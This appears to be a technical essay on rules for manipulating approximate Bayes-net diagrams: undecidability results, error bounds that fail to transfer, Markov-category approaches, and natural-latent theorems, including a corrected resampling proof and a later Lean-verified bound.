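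No algorithm can always decide whether a set of conditional independences implies another. Li (2022) proved this in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, and Kühne and Yashfe proved it independently. Both proofs translate a problem from algebra into probability. Li's starts with the problem of deciding whether some equations between products imply another equation in every finite system that has an associative multiplication and an identity element. Yuri Gurevich showed in 1966 that no algorithm can always solve this problem.

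Li expresses algebra through independence by using triples of variables in which any two are independent and together determine the third, as in the xor example. All three variables must be uniform and have the same number of possible values. Li links seven variables through overlapping triples, which forces their values to behave like the elements of a group, with some variables equal to sums of others.

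This proof needs an unlimited number of premises, so it didn't settle whether the problem is decidable for small sets of diagrams. Li's 2024 paper shows that it is decidable with one diagram as the premise and undecidable with two. The construction for two diagrams uses variables that carry information about a common source U. In one diagram, the information passes from U to Y, through a series of further variables, and on to Z. In the other, it passes from U to Z and then to Y. If both diagrams hold, Y, Z and all the variables between them must carry exactly the same information about U. Li can then use the variables in between as copies and attach a separate algebraic condition to each.

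None of these papers mentions Wentworth and Lorell's rules, so applying the results to Kosoy's question is an inference. It is a small one, because Li uses the same factorization as they do to define what it means to satisfy a diagram. The set of moves Kosoy hoped for can't exist, because it would put an undecidable problem in NP, and every problem in NP is decidable.

No list of rules can be complete if a computer can check each step of a proof, even if proofs can be any length. If a complete list existed, one computer could work through all possible derivations while another searched for counterexamples, first among distributions whose variables have at most two values, then at most three, and so on. Each stage of the second search would finish, because the problem is decidable when the number of values is limited. One of the computers would eventually succeed, so together they would solve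 an undecidable problem.

Every rule in the post except reordering is still valid, so proofs that use only those rules still hold. For any fixed number of variables there are only finitely many diagrams, so undecidability only arises when the number is unlimited. Some special cases also have complete solutions. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) notes one, where every independence statement involves all the variables. One of Li's two diagrams needs Y before Z and the other needs Z before Y, so they have no shared ordering. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the question for the pairs of diagrams that the Frankenstein rule can combine.

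### Exact implications that fail approximately

Wentworth's theorem doesn't extend to several premises. Its proof builds a distribution $Q$ that satisfies $G_1$, but $Q$ may not satisfy a second premise. There may be no distribution close to $P$ that satisfies both premises.

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, give an example with four variables. If A and B are independent, C and D are independent given A and also given B, and B and C are independent given D, then C and D must be independent. Now consider this distribution, which they adapt from earlier work:

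| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first three independences hold exactly. The last, between B and C given D, is off by 0.00029 bits, but the mutual information between C and D is 0.0098 bits, about 34 times as much. If we replace the two probabilities of 0.01 with 0.001 and adjust the others to match, the conclusion's error is about 350 times the premise's. No fixed multiple of the premises' errors bounds the conclusion's error in every case.

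The exact implication follows from an inequality of František Matúš, which holds for every positive whole number $k$:

$$I(C;D)\le I(C;D|A)+\tfrac{k+3}{2}I(C;D|B)+I(A;B)+\tfrac{k-1}{2}I(B;C|D)+\tfrac1k I(B;D|C)$$

When the premises are exact, only the last term is left, and we can make it as small as we like by increasing $k$. When $I(B;C|D)$ is slightly above zero, a large $k$ magnifies it. For the table, the best $k$ is about 80, which bounds the conclusion's error at 0.023 bits. So the approximate conclusion still has some value, but its error can shrink much more slowly than the premises' errors.

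*Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) gives a more extreme, geometric example. It uses a plane whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime $q$. C is a random non-vertical line, A and B are independent random points on it, and D is a random parabola that meets the line at exactly those points. The premises are that A and B are independent, both unconditionally and given C, and that C and D are independent given either point. If all of these held exactly, C and D would be independent. Only the unconditional independence of A and B fails, with an error of $(\log_2 q)/q$ bits, because the points coincide with probability $1/q$. But a given parabola meets only about half of all lines, so C and D share $(q-1)/q$ bits. For $q=1009$, a premise error of 0.01 bits leads to a conclusion error of 0.999 bits.

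Whether a new exact rule has a usable error bound therefore depends on how it can be proved. Kenig and Suciu show that proportional bounds exist for any implication that follows from Shannon's basic inequalities (entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative). But their general guarantee is very weak, because the multiplier for $n$ variables may be as large as $(2^n)!$, which is about 20 trillion for four variables. Wentworth and Lorell's rules only add errors together, with a multiplier of one.

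### Do the rules follow from category theory?

Kosoy also asked whether the rules could follow from the axioms of some type of category. Category theory studies how processes compose. The processes in a *Markov category* behave like random ones, in that we can run them in sequence or side by side, and copy or discard their outputs. String diagrams, the usual way to draw such processes, look a lot like Bayes nets, with boxes for the processes and wires for the variables that pass between them. Kosoy suggested that each rule might become a theorem about string diagrams in any Markov category.

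A commenter, Lorxus, reported partial success after spending a summer on this approach at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Lorxus had derived the joint independence rule as a short lemma, using only rewriting steps that every Markov category allows. For three variables, the exact rule needs little more than discarding and substitution. One premise is that $X_2$ is independent of the other two, $P[X_1,X_2,X_3]=P[X_2]\,P[X_1,X_3]$. Discarding $X_1$ from both sides leaves $P[X_2,X_3]=P[X_2]\,P[X_3]$. Substituting this into the premise for $X_1$, which is $P[X_1,X_2,X_3]=P[X_1]\,P[X_2,X_3]$, gives $P[X_1,X_2,X_3]=P[X_1]\,P[X_2]\,P[X_3]$.

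Lorxus thought factorization transfer becomes trivial in this setting, as its exact version already is. The Frankenstein and stitching rules are harder because both involve arbitrary choices about which diagram supplies a variable's parents. Lorxus expected they would have to be added as assumptions rather than derived. The axioms of a Markov category don't include a measure of divergence, so the error bounds would need further structure.

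Lorxus doubted that a full classification existed, because whoever sets up the category chooses which rules to build in. This is a looser claim than undecidability. Kosoy replied that her question about Bayes nets was a separate one. A rule that holds for every probability distribution might fail in some other Markov category, so the categorical version could have fewer rules.

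## What have the rules been used to prove, and where did they fall short?

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the rules for proofs about natural latents. These proofs involve two kinds of variable. An observable, such as one roll of a die, is a variable that agents make predictions about. A latent, such as the die's bias, is a variable that an agent adds to its model to explain the observables.

A latent satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent given the latent. It satisfies *redundancy* if we can recover the information about it from only part of the observables. A *natural latent* satisfies both. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent for a thousand rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give almost the same estimate of it as all thousand.

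Two agents can make the same predictions with different latents, so a concept in one agent's model may have no counterpart in the other's. But if the concept is a natural latent, any agent whose own latent mediates between the same observables has the information needed to express that concept.

### The proof the rules were written for

The 2023 post ends with a proof about two agents who model the same observables $X_1,\dots,X_n$. The first agent's latent, $M$, satisfies mediation. The second agent's latent, $N$, satisfies redundancy in a fairly weak sense: for each $i$, someone who knows all the other observables learns nothing about $N$ from $X_i$. It follows that $N$ is independent of the observables given $M$. For example, $M$ might be the exact shape and weight distribution of a die, and $N$ a rough probability of rolling a six. Someone who knows $M$ can't predict the rolls any better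 by learning $N$.

Write $X_{-i}$ for all the observables except $X_i$. The proof starts from three kinds of diagram:

- $M\to X_j$ for every $j$, with error $\varepsilon_M$ (mediation)
- $X_i\to X_{-i}\to N$ for each $i$, with error $\varepsilon_i$ (redundancy)
- $M\leftarrow X\to N$, with error $\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}$, because the agents' latents are related only through the observables

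The last diagram makes the observables a Markov blanket between $M$ and $N$, so we can stitch the mediation diagram to each redundancy diagram. Every observable keeps $M$ as its parent, and $N$ gets the parents $X_{-i}$:

$$P[M]\;\prod_j P[X_j\mid M]\;P[N\mid X_{-i}]$$

The error of this diagram is at most $\varepsilon_M+\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}$.

Next, we add arrows until $M$, $N$ and the variables in $X_{-i}$ form a complete subgraph. No arrows enter this subgraph from outside, so we can safely reorder it to put $N$ first and $M$ second. In the new diagram, $N$ has no parents, the only parent of $M$ is $N$, and the only parent of $X_i$ is $M$. The error bound stays the same.

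There are now $n$ of these diagrams, one for each $i$, and they share the ordering $N,M,X_1,\dots,X_n$. The Frankenstein rule lets us take the parents of each $X_i$ from the $i$th diagram, where its only parent is $M$. That gives $N\to M\to X_i$ for every $i$. Finally we merge the observables into a single node $X$ and re-root the chain at $M$ to get $N\leftarrow M\to X$, which is the conclusion. Adding up the errors gives

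$$I(N;X\mid M)\;\le\; n\,\varepsilon_M+n\,\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}+\sum_i\varepsilon_i$$

If every starting diagram is off by 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.3 bits for ten observables. For a thousand rolls of a die it is 30 bits, which is probably more information than $N$ contains. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables, for example by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. If each diagram is again off by 0.01 bits, the bound falls to 0.06 bits. Grouping can't increase the mediation error, but it makes redundancy a stricter condition, because each half of the rolls now has to give the information about $N$ on its own. For a die this adds little error, since 500 rolls are plenty to estimate the bias.

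The conclusion doesn't imply that $M$ determines $N$. The second agent could toss a coin in private and include the result in $N$. All the starting diagrams would still hold, but $M$ would contain no information about the toss.

### Latents that the observables determine

To exclude this kind of noise, the 2025 paper uses a stronger form of redundancy, in which each observable alone determines the latent. It represents "$X$ determines $Y$" with the diagram $Y\leftarrow X\to Y$, which contains two copies of $Y$. This diagram requires $Y$ to be independent of itself given $X$, which is possible only if $X$ leaves no uncertainty about $Y$. The error is the information that $Y$ shares with itself given $X$. This equals the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, the average number of bits needed to specify $Y$ to someone who already knows $X$.

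The notation comes from an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, along with a rule for using it, the Dangly Bit Lemma. Under the lemma, if $Y\leftarrow X\to Y$ holds to within $\varepsilon$ and another diagram that includes $X$ holds to within $\varepsilon'$, we can attach a copy of $Y$ to that diagram as a child of $X$, and the result holds to within $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$. The new copy adds an error of $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, where $Z$ is the rest of the diagram. This can't exceed $H(Y\mid X)$, because nothing can share more information with $Y$ than there is uncertainty about $Y$.

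The main theorem now takes only a few lines. Let $\Lambda$ mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, and let each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine another latent $\Lambda'$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. Start from the mediation diagram and use the lemma twice, attaching one copy of $\Lambda'$ to each observable:

$$\Lambda'\leftarrow X_1\leftarrow\Lambda\to X_2\to\Lambda'$$

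Then discard $X_1$ and $X_2$, which can't increase a KL divergence. This leaves $\Lambda'\leftarrow\Lambda\to\Lambda'$. (The conditional probabilities left over may not be exactly those of the true distribution, but by the factorization transfer rule, putting in the true ones can't increase the error either.) So

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In words, a mediator determines any latent that is redundant in this sense. The post compares $\Lambda$ to a pipe between the two observables. If the same information appears at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

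Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is $\Lambda$, and it mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result from the first batch is $\Lambda'$. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the entropy of the majority result given the bias. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual entropy is about 0.041 bits.

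The paper also proves a converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. A natural latent gives her that guarantee by the theorem, and the converse is that only a natural latent does. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it mediates trivially: given $X_1$, there is nothing left to learn about $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. With approximations, the same holds to within the error she is willing to accept.

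### The resampling claim

Agents' latents may still contain noise, and it would be convenient if we could always strip it out. For two observables, a *stochastic* natural latent is one for which three errors are small:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1),\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2),\qquad I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The first two are for redundancy and the third is for mediation. A *deterministic* natural latent must meet the stronger redundancy conditions, with $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ small. Suppose two strings of random bits have the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent. If we add an independent coin toss to it, the result is still a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because neither string determines the toss.

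When the errors are zero, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, and in April 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof. On 22 August they published their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the deterministic latent's errors are at most nine times the stochastic one's.

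That proof depended on a claim from another August post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling a latent from $X_2$ means replacing its value with a new one, $\Lambda'$, drawn from $P[\Lambda\mid X_2]$. The new latent depends on $X_1$ only through $X_2$, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The post claimed that the error in the other, $I(\Lambda';X_2\mid X_1)$, is at most nine times the original error. The rest of the larger proof merged values of the resampled latent until it became a function of the observables.

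The argument for the factor of nine began by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks all the errors in proportion, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. Then it replaced the KL divergence with an approximation,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\approx 2\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P[x]}-\sqrt{Q[x]}\big)^2$$

The square root of the right-hand side behaves like an ordinary distance. The proof uses three steps, each of length at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the total distance is at most $3\sqrt\varepsilon$, and its square is at most $9\varepsilon$.

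In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the approximation was invalid while trying to improve the bound. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. The approximation is only good when $P[x]/Q[x]$ is close to 1, and blanking out the latent makes the probabilities small without changing their ratios. If a rare outcome is 100 times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximate one, and making the outcome rarer doesn't reduce that factor.

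They also had a counterexample with a ratio above 10. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had taken them for rounding errors. Gillen also suspected an error and spent a day looking for the bug. Calculations at higher precision showed the counterexample was real, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the ratio had no upper limit.

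### Why KL divergence allows it

A small example violates the bound. In it, a machine is broken on one day in a million. An inspection always shows whether the machine is broken. An alarm rings whenever it is broken, and also on one other day in a million. The latent is whether the machine is broken, and the observables are the inspection result and whether the alarm rings.

The inspection determines the latent, and mediation is exact. The only error comes from the alarm, which rings on two days in a million. When it rings, the machine is equally likely to be broken or working, so the error is two millionths of a bit.

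Now resample the latent from the alarm. On silent days the new latent is "sound", and on days when the alarm rings it is a fair coin toss. Sometimes it will be "broken" when the inspection shows a sound machine. Someone who has seen only the inspection gives this a probability of about one in two million, but the alarm raises it to one half. The alarm therefore gives a lot of extra information about the new latent on those rare days, and the error comes to about 10.2 millionths of a bit, 5.1 times the original. If we change both rates from one in a million to one in a trillion, the ratio rises to 10.1. Each further halving adds another 0.25, without limit. (The claim assumed that every combination has positive probability, but we can give the missing combinations probabilities so small that they hardly affect the errors.)

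KL divergence allows this because a log-ratio can be arbitrarily large and is weighted only by its probability under the true distribution. In the original distribution, a working machine never counts as broken, so this combination adds nothing to the original errors. Resampling can produce the combination, so it counts toward the new error, which is averaged under the new distribution.

The resampling claim was not one of the 2023 rules, though it measured error the same way. All the averages in those rules are under a single distribution $P$, so they don't have this problem. The theorem about mediators is also unaffected, since its proof doesn't use resampling.

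In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result that also keeps the average under the original distribution. If we resample from one observable and then from the other, the divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. For the machine, this divergence is 1.7 millionths of a bit, and the bound is 2 millionths. But the result doesn't bound the errors of the resampled latent itself, and the larger proof needed such a bound.

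### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell rescued the resampling claim by replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$JS(U\,\|\,V)=\tfrac12 D\Big(U\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{U+V}{2}\Big)+\tfrac12 D\Big(V\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{U+V}{2}\Big)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between $U$ and $V$, then shows us a sample from the one they chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between $U$ and $V$ is the information the sample gives us about how the coin landed, so it is never more than 1 bit. Its square root is a true distance, so a proof can go through intermediate distributions and add up the distances between them without approximation.

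With errors measured this way, resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero. The other redundancy error and the mediation error are at most five times the sum of the three original errors. In the machine example, the resampled error is about 0.9 times the original, no matter how rare the breakdowns are.

Most of the 2023 rules rely on the split by variable, which doesn't work for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lorell wasn't sure whether to switch the rest of the work to that divergence.

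### Recovering the theorem

Although resampling failed, a stochastic natural latent might still imply a deterministic one under KL divergence. It does in the machine example, because the original latent was already deterministic. Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof or a counterexample.

They noted that two deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent has perfect redundancy, and its mediation error is $I(X_1;X_2)$. A latent that copies $X_1$ has perfect mediation, and its only error is $H(X_1\mid X_2)$. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, these errors are 0.53 and 0.47 bits, and no deterministic latent does better than the copy. But a noisy latent that equals the coins' shared result when they agree, and a random result when they don't, has three errors that total only 0.38 bits.

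In searches over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. A bound would have followed from showing that a stochastic latent can't do much better than both the constant latent and the copy. A reader ruled out this approach with an example of two strings that have the same first half. If each half is $k$ bits long, the constant and the copy each have an error of $k$ bits, but using the shared half as the latent gives no error. Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture in a year or two.

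It took less than one. On 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

$$H(\Gamma| X_1)+H(\Gamma| X_2)+I(X_1;X_2|\Gamma)\le C\big[I(\Lambda;X_2| X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1| X_2)+I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)\big]$$

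for every latent $\Lambda$. Lorell's proof had $C=1771$. Contributors using AI models then lowered it to 698 and later to 96. Another result shows that $C$ has to be at least 1.948, slightly above the ratio from the numerical searches.

The size of $C$ matters in practice. For two yes-or-no observables, the errors of the constant latent and the copy add up to at most 1 bit, so the better of the two has an error of at most 0.5 bits. With $C=96$, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than about 0.005 bits, and with $C=1771$, only if they add up to less than about 0.0003 bits.

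A later Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. Another improvement, which one contributor had hoped for, turned out to be impossible. A deterministic latent can't always mediate at least as well as the stochastic one while keeping its redundancy errors within a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. One counterexample uses the two coins that agree 90% of the time and a latent that shows the first coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than a constant, with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates as well therefore can't be constant, and the redundancy errors of any non-constant deterministic latent add up to at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent shows the coin less often.
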